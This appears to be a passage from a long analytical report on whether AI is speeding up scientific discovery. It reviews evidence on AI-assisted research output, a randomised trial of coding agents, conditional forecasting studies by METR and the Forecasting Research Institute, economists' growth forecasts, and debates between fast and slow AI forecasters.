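To detect AI use, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared how often each word appeared in the two versions, and used the differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted an author as an adopter from the first flagged paper onwards, and compared that author's output before and after adoption with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

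Among scientists who adopted AI, output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gain was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at up to 89%, and smaller for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, at 24% to 46%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing English, which would get results published sooner but wouldn't produce more of them.

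The increase was also in the number of papers rather than the number of good papers. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be accepted by a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Fluent, elaborate prose used to be a rough sign of careful work, but now anyone can produce it with a language model.

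Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't shown causation. An author can be flagged only by posting a paper, so the adoption date always falls in a month when the author posted one, and scientists may take up AI just as they have several papers to finish. The detector may also be unreliable. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that two such methods, one from the same line of work, flagged manuscripts written before language models were available. These false positives would also fall mostly on people who write a lot.

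One of their results comes from a natural experiment. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, while Google had nothing comparable in wide use. Compared with people who reached arXiv through Google, Bing users then opened books 26% more often and read slightly newer papers. Adopters' reference lists also shifted towards books and less-cited work. These results are compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because a chatbot can widen what scientists read while machine-learning methods steer them towards problems with plenty of data.

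### A randomised trial of coding agents

Anthropic's trial avoids the selection problem by assigning access at random. In March 2026 its economists recruited social scientists who hadn't yet taken up coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. They surveyed this group and a control group over six months. The group given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

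A social science project can easily take two years to become a paper, so the lack of extra papers after six months is weak evidence against a later rise. Access to the agent also made only a modest difference to how people worked. In the group with access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, and 39% used it to test whether results held up under other assumptions, compared with 28%. The trial measured the effect of a company offering people an agent, which is smaller than the effect of reorganising a research group around one.

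Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had taken up agents on their own. They produced more research than non-users, and an automated grader rated their work higher. Studying only this group would have made it look as though agents raised both output and quality. In the randomized comparison, researchers assigned to use agents started more work but, so far, have not finished more, much like the GitHub developers whose code grew far faster than their releases. Anthropic sells the agent, so it had no commercial reason to play down its effect.

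### Two readings of the same figures

Slow forecasters argue that although most scientists use AI, it has yet to speed up discovery noticeably. The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey say AI saves them almost 7 hours a week. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 is about 1.2 times as productive, before allowing for enthusiasts' tendency to overrate their own gains. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), a study of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, reaches the same conclusion as the slow forecasters. The growth in papers also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's production-progress paradox.

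Even keen users of AI expect a speed-up well short of compressed progress. Of about 250 scientists in OpenAI's survey, who had signed up for a research version of ChatGPT, 98% expected AI to bring discoveries in their field sooner. They were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). About half expected it three to six years early, a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2.5 times (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026). About 45% also said that time spent checking ChatGPT's answers limited its value.

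Fast forecasters reply that this evidence concerns assistants. An assistant speeds up a scientist's reading or coding, but the scientist still sets the pace. According to the estimates behind Anthropic's study, the average researcher spends only a little over a third of their working time on research and the rest on teaching, reviewing and other duties. An autonomous AI researcher could spend all its working time on research. At human speed and for the same hours, it would do as much research as 2.7 human scientists, without any of them having to change their habits.

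In Anthropic's scenarios, research output would double in statistics and rise by 41% in chemistry if every scientist used today's AI wherever it could help, according to 新智元. If AI did all the work that isn't physical, output would rise 15- or 16-fold in statistics and economics but only three- or fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where people do about 40% of the work by hand. The 15- or 16-fold rise follows from the model's assumption that $6 of AI replaces $95 of a researcher's time. The three- or fourfold rise is close to the 3.3 that Jones's equation gives at θ = −1. These scenarios rest on assumptions, and they give fast forecasters a reason to discount present-day figures in some fields, but a much weaker one in biology.

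### Would autonomous researchers have to wait for scientists?

Mathematics is the best evidence for the fast forecasters' reply. It had one of the lowest rates of adoption in the count of public code, yet its most famous problems are being solved faster than ever. A single mathematician at an AI company could work on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude before most mathematicians used agents. The company needed no laboratory, the questions were already famous, and a computer could check the answer. Other fields lack at least one of these advantages.

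AI companies have mostly partnered with institutes that already have laboratories. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's agreements with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to build agents into scientists' daily work, so AI's effect there does depend on scientists' habits. A company could instead build its own laboratories, as Capable did for drug testing. If AI-run laboratories did a ninth of a field's experimental work and produced findings ten times as fast as before, the field's output would double even if every other laboratory carried on as usual. A tenfold rise would require nearly all of the field's laboratories to work that way, which is possible only if existing institutions join in.

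Choosing questions depends less on ownership than on judgment, and AI's judgment is improving unevenly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes a similar experience with a toolkit for exact calculations that he built with Claude. Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but these were often technically correct and scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. For now, AI still depends on scientists' attention, though those scientists don't have to adopt AI themselves.

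The people who decide whether to accept results may be the hardest to bypass. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes running a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles, with no work required from the original authors. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, and in 923 it developed an extension that the original authors hadn't included. This is the kind of work fast forecasters have in mind. But a flagged discrepancy may be a typing error or a false result, and somebody has to find out which. At two hours per article, checking them all would take one economist working full time almost four years.

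AI can do part of the checking. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, cite a test of econometric tasks in which agents that could run and revise their own code raised their share of correct results from 79% to 97%. They also found that agents' code was complex and the reasons for its analytical choices unclear, which makes the code harder for a person to vouch for. In laboratory science, a result is usually accepted when another team reproduces it. Scientists already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Codreanu and colleagues. Autonomous researchers that proposed ideas without running experiments would add to that backlog.

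So the reply holds where a company can own everything the research needs and a machine can check the result. Elsewhere, autonomous AI researchers could start without waiting for scientists, but other people would still have to carry out much of the work, or at least accept its results.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Growth in users, papers and hours saved is consistent with both fast and slow forecasts. Findings that an independent team has reproduced or a computer has verified are more useful for deciding between them, especially alongside a measure of how much of the work agents did without direction.

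| Observation | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
| Agents run most projects in a field from question to result, and several years later the field confirms no more findings than before | Slow, because autonomy arrived and discovery didn't speed up |
| Confirmed findings rise only as scientists take up agents and reorganise around them | Gradual, with the pace depending on diffusion |
| Confirmed findings jump in a field where few scientists use agents | Fast, as in mathematics |
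| A laboratory run by AI confirms several times as many findings as similar laboratories with the same equipment | Fast, if others can copy it |
| Untested hypotheses pile up while the number of experiments stays flat | Slow, because experiments set the pace |

The top row requires agents that work alone. If scientists used agents more but kept directing each step, fast forecasters could fairly say that nobody had tested their claim.

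A small speed-up in science would take years to detect. Suppose a field confirms 20 important findings in an average year, and chance alone moves the count by four or five. A 1.2-fold speed-up would add four findings a year, and it would take about five years for the increase to stand out. A tenfold speed-up would be obvious within months. The lack of a visible change so far is therefore good evidence that today's assistants haven't sped up science tenfold, but almost no evidence on whether they have made it 20% faster.

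Quantitative social science may be the best place to look next. Regular use of agents there doubled in seven months, most of the work is done on a computer, and many journals publish the data and code others need to check a result. If agents can speed up a field that lacks both laboratories and formal proofs, the number of independently reproduced findings there should start to rise within two or three years.

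## What debates and forecasting exercises reveal about the disagreement

A change in the number of confirmed findings would take years to detect, but researchers can question forecasters now. Some have brought together forecasters who expect fast and slow progress to find out where they disagree. Others have asked forecasters what they would expect if autonomous AI arrived, which shows how much of the disagreement its arrival would resolve.

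### A workshop and a joint essay

In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where people with opposing views of AI's future looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. The participants, who included Sayash Kapoor and *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, were surprised to find none.

The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, then got both teams to write down what they agreed on. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the two teams agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expect that people who lose one task to AI will move on to another, and that research will speed up only moderately because the steps AI can't do will hold it back. They also agree that strong AGI "developed and deployed" within the next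 decade would not be a normal technology, since it could take up new tasks as easily as people can.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about when and how strong AGI would arrive. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, each two to four years later than the date that person had given in April. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company could build strong AGI in the laboratory, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

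On these terms, most of the gap is about whether and how such AI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor resemble Mara, the invented forecaster from the opening section who thinks such AI is very unlikely to arrive but expects a great deal to follow if it does. That is surprising, because they spend much of their essay arguing that effects come slowly even when capabilities advance quickly, which is closer to Tom's view.

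The agreement about consequences is weaker than it looks, partly because the definition of strong AGI is so broad. Besides working alone, the AI has to match top humans at learning and adapting, and do virtually everything else people can do, faster and more cheaply. If AI could do all that, people would have almost no research tasks left, and nearly any model would predict a large speed-up. An agent that could work unaided for a month but couldn't learn from its mistakes would be highly autonomous but wouldn't meet the definition.

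The word "deployed" also matters because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that institutions would hand over the work quickly, and assuming deployment within a decade means assuming that they did. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues against the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists. The joint essay's condition leaves out this disagreement, which is about consequences.

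Finally, nobody attached a number to "not normal". A threefold speed-up of science would be abnormal, and so would a fiftyfold one.

One reader asked about the case in between, in which AI does 60–70% of AI research tasks and people still supply the important ideas. The *AI 2027* team had said in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that AI did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, so this middle range is no longer hypothetical, but the two camps have agreed on very little about it.

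### The shared predictions in December 2026

The essay is only a year old, but several of its predictions can already be compared with events.

| Shared prediction, November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI can't work autonomously for long periods | Already wrong for some tasks, as Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May |
| Before strong AGI, research speeds up, but not dramatically | Unclear: METR puts Anthropic's progress at about twice the earlier rate |
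| AI may saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: METR has had to add much longer tasks |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | No longer shared: the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of something similar before 2028 |
| In early 2029, AI can't independently discover new science | Already doubtful in mathematics, but still plausible in laboratory science |

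The last prediction matters most for the speed of science. Whether it has failed depends on what "independently" means. AI has generated proofs of important open problems, so if it means finding the argument without a person's help, the prediction failed in mathematics more than two years before its deadline. If it also means deciding which question is worth asking, the prediction has held up much better, because mathematicians had already made the problems famous. In laboratory science, people still do most of the physical work, as Ginkgo's staff did for GPT-5.

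The *AI 2027* camp had agreed to this prediction "only barely". Still, both camps erred in the same direction, which is a reason not to treat agreement between opponents as strong evidence. They had all watched the same AI systems in 2025, and probably generalised from the same weaknesses.

They also agreed that nobody should be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. That agreement is compatible with almost any outcome, so they planned to develop measures that would show early on which of their two futures was arriving.

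### Dividing a disagreement with conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts more precisely separate disagreement about the arrival of autonomous AI from disagreement about its effects. Two forecasters each estimate the probability of an outcome, then estimate it again assuming autonomous AI has arrived. If their second estimates are much closer than their first, they were mostly disagreeing about arrival. If the gap remains, they disagree about what autonomous AI would do.

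METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events but no special knowledge of AI. Their main task was to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large an increase in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

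Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

| Forecast (group medians) | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI progress triples in speed | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
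| The same, if a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% | Much lower for some |
| Chance of each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and says that forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, without specifying which forecasters. METR's own account shows that the superforecasters raised their estimate from 8% to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs.

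The gap between the groups was 12 percentage points before the condition and 2.5 after it. By that measure, disagreement about whether AI would manage month-long research projects explains about four-fifths of the gap. METR concludes that seeing whether AI succeeds at such projects would settle most of the dispute about faster AI progress.

It is less clear why the experts didn't move. A forecaster's overall estimate should equal

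p × c + (1 − p) × n,

where p is the chance that AI manages the projects, c is the chance of a tripling if it does, and n is the chance if it doesn't. For the superforecasters, 8% overall and 18% for c mean that p can't be higher than 44%, even if n is zero. For the experts, 20% and 20.5% are almost equal, so either they were nearly certain that AI would manage the projects or they thought it would make almost no difference. If n were 5%, p would have to be about 97%. If n were 20%, the condition would tell them next to nothing. (Group medians needn't obey this equation exactly, so these are rough guides.)

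The next row suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The experts thought a tripling more likely than not if AI could replace human researchers, a much stronger condition than finishing a month-long project, but some superforecasters were far more sceptical even then. The two groups agreed about the effects of one kind of autonomy and disagreed again about a more complete kind, so the share of the disagreement that autonomy explains depends on which kind the question specifies.

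Both groups thought a tripling unlikely even assuming month-long autonomy. The deadline may partly explain this. The last two-year period that ends before 2029 starts in January 2027, so an acceleration that began in mid-2027 might not count, even if it became enormous by the end of 2028.

METR asked participants about societal outcomes such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold resolved almost none of their disagreement about these outcomes. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which widens the gap in percentage points. For example, doubling 0.4% and 18% gives 0.8% and 36%.

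The written explanations partly account for the remaining gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that. Some of the gap is therefore about AGI's arrival, because people could imagine different AI under the same condition. The rest is about physical and technical barriers and how people would respond, which superforecasters expected to prevent extreme changes.

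The study had 18 participants, so one person's change of mind can move a group's median. METR calls some of the figures fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The eight experts are themselves forecasters of AI progress, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. The study is best treated as a demonstration of the method. It covers the speed of AI progress, and nobody seems to have run the same exercise on discoveries in biology.

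### Economists who assume very capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to the economy in a much larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030.

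In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish projects in months or days that used to take years. Respondents had to assume that AI could do these things as cheaply and reliably as people, but they could still expect slow adoption.

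On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecast for American GDP growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. People who work on AI expected 5.3% in the rapid case, still far below the 30% that some theorists consider possible.

Total factor productivity tracks the speed of science more closely than GDP does. For 2030, the economists forecast productivity growth of 1.2% a year overall and 2.0% in the rapid scenario, about 1.7 times as fast. The people who work on AI forecast 1.2% and 1.9%. Both groups had just read that autonomous researchers could compress years of work into months, yet neither expected productivity to grow twice as fast in the rapid scenario as overall. This doesn't mean they expected slow science, because discoveries take a long time to affect productivity,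 but the ratio between the economists' two forecasts was the same for 2050.

This result seems to contradict the joint essay, whose authors all agreed that very capable AI would transform the world. Much of the difference arises because Karger and colleagues asked respondents to assume only capabilities, while the essay assumed deployment as well. Economists who doubted that a big change would follow most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. If the survey had also asked them to assume rapid adoption, their forecasts would probably have been higher, though nobody knows by how much.

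According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the fifth of economists with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 often expected scientific and technological breakthroughs to outweigh problems such as an ageing population. The economists generally agreed that AI could add most to growth by speeding up research, but they disagreed about whether it would.

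### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion before Karger and colleagues published. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares 14 published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in a model from Epoch AI. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get 18% growth by assuming that AI automates all work within 20 years, while most of the estimates below 1.5 points assume that AI affects a limited share of today's tasks. Cunningham took this to mean that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

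Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance in their respondents' forecasts, a measure of how widely the predicted outcomes spread, by source. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, 84% of the variance came from individuals' own uncertainty, 16.1% from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and 0.3% from economists disagreeing about which scenario would happen. About 98% of the disagreement between economists was therefore about the consequences of a given scenario.

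The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress was, but this explains little of the spread in their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 3.3% in the rapid scenario and about 2.4% otherwise, so moving from 6.7% to 20% would add only about 0.12 percentage points to a forecast. The middle half of their overall forecasts ran from 2% to 3%, a range about eight times as wide. Variance is based on squared differences, so a gap an eighth as wide contributes only about a seventieth as much variance.

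The arrival of rapid AI made little difference to these economists' growth forecasts because they expected it to have little effect. If they had believed that rapid AI would bring 30% growth, the same difference between 6.7% and 20% would have moved the forecast by almost four percentage points, and the timing of AI would have accounted for most of their disagreement. Timing also matters little for the invented forecaster Tom, because he expects only a small speed-up.

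Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so it also counts disagreement about which of the two was coming as disagreement about consequences. The middle half of economists put the chance of the slow scenario between 17% and 60%, and they expected growth of 2.0% in it, compared with 2.6% in the moderate one. Moving from one end of that range to the other would change a forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is more than the disagreement about rapid AI contributes, but much less than a full point.

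Cunningham and Karger's team can both be right, because they compared different things. Published models usually assume one level of AI and calculate what follows, so that assumption drives the result. Modellers don't always believe their results. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's model, said he didn't personally expect 30% growth in the next ten years. Karger and colleagues' respondents had to consider the same levels of AI, and within the range they imagined, they disagreed mostly about economics. Few of them seem to have held views as extreme as those in the AI industry.

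A later survey adds some support. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave the same scenarios to another panel. The new panel thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but made almost the same economic forecasts. This suggests that people can become more confident that very capable AI is coming without expecting it to have a much larger economic effect.

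The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has made a medical forecast that is closer to Amodei's subject. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid AI progress could raise life expectancy by 10 years and lead to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate. Ten more years would be an enormous achievement, but far short of the 150-year life expectancy that Amodei suggests.

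### Similar forecasts for different reasons

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a panel that has answered regular surveys since June 2025. Its members include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, and the institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. The panel is unusually useful for learning why people hold a view, because members write explanations as well as giving numbers.

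In the survey of November and December 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar forecasts for AI companies and AI research, but for very different reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some explained high company valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring more people. If agents improved sharply next year, the second group would feel confirmed and the first would have to change their minds.

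Survey wording can also hide what a number means. In an early result from the panel, experts predicted that 23% of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the world. This looked like a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but a panel could be certain that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of its members to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. Using that figure as the probability of arrival in a calculation like Ines's would have given the wrong answer.

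For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first helps people write code, then takes over parts of a research project, and finally runs the whole research cycle.

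Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would get AI there. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and one doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of those fifteen expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could easily generate ideas and that the hard part was recognising the good ones. These disagreements are about whether and when AI will get there, and they concern judgment more than task length.

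Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons for doubting that this would lead to an explosion in AI capabilities, most often a shortage of computing power.

Where people work may affect what they feel able to say. One company researcher said that seeing the pace of progress from the inside had shaped their view, because earlier objections had turned out to be false. Some sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress and attract people who already believe in rapid AI progress. In universities, a researcher who talks about an intelligence explosion may seem like a crank. Both pressures push people towards their colleagues' views, so 11 similar answers from AI companies are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones.

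The sample can't show how common any view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, 25 of whom agreed to take part, and recruited some of them through other participants. One researcher grouped the themes alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories. The interviews predate most of the evidence on AI-run research discussed in earlier sections.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

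Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on tests that run on computers. In the panel's survey of late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The advance was smaller than the percentages suggest, because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and other models had already solved three of those between them. In earlier work, the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on several older benchmarks.

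Mathematics offers a more striking example. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize (*Wave 2*, 2025). The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and Alpöge's proof with Claude, reported in the Williams article cited earlier, came about 14 months after the survey.

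In the laboratory, forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated AI's help. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial of beginners learning biology before it was published. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity and virology. One trial doesn't establish a pattern, but the error is what one would expect if forecasters judged AI's help in a laboratory by its scores on written tests.

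The *AI 2027* team has a fairly good record over short periods. In a contest to predict AI progress during 2025, Larsen finished 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their largest errors came from overestimating results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The published rankings include only staff who agreed to share their names, and they cover a single year. The contest also asked mostly about capabilities, so it provides very little evidence about whether the team is right about what would follow from them.

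Nobody yet knows whether people who forecast well over a year also forecast well over ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the institute is waiting for the 2030 questions in its 2022 tournament to find out. Until then, a good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is a much stronger reason to trust someone's dates for capable AI than their estimate of how much it would speed up medicine.

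### Three debates and the point on which each turned

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated explosive economic growth in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. They mostly discussed the consequences of AI being able to do most human work, and they disagreed mainly about how much the remaining bottlenecks would slow growth. Besiroglu emphasised that AI workers could multiply in a way people can't, including in research. Clancy expected slow experiments, physical construction and rules to hold progress back for longer.

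Karger and colleagues report that Besiroglu and Erdil put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. They listed regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want as reasons it might not happen.

Cotra and Narayanan's exchange was mostly about arrival, and specifically whether AI that has learned in a laboratory can cope with the outside world or has to learn each new kind of work through slow practice there. Cotra asked what would change Narayanan's mind. According to a commenter on *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, he said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026 would change his view considerably.

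That was a good test because it required AI to be useful before anyone had adapted it to a particular workplace. Narayanan would probably say that AI hasn't passed, since he measured accuracy and reliability in 2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster. Someone who lets an agent build software for days might disagree. The two of them never set a limit on how often the assistant could fail, and that is now the main point in dispute.

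At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei's and Hassabis's views were much closer together. Both expected AGI or something like it, Amodei sooner. They disagreed about how soon AI could improve itself without human involvement. Amodei expected AI to speed up the building of its successors by writing code and doing AI research. Hassabis agreed that this was easier to imagine in coding and mathematics, where AI can check its answers. He thought natural science would take longer because someone has to test new compounds and physics predictions by experiment, and because AI still could not come up with the right question.

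Events since January fit Hassabis's division between fields fairly well, and Amodei's essay already allowed for slow experiments. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much speeding up AI research would help biologists, which depends on whether better AI can replace slow experiments in addition to designing good ones.
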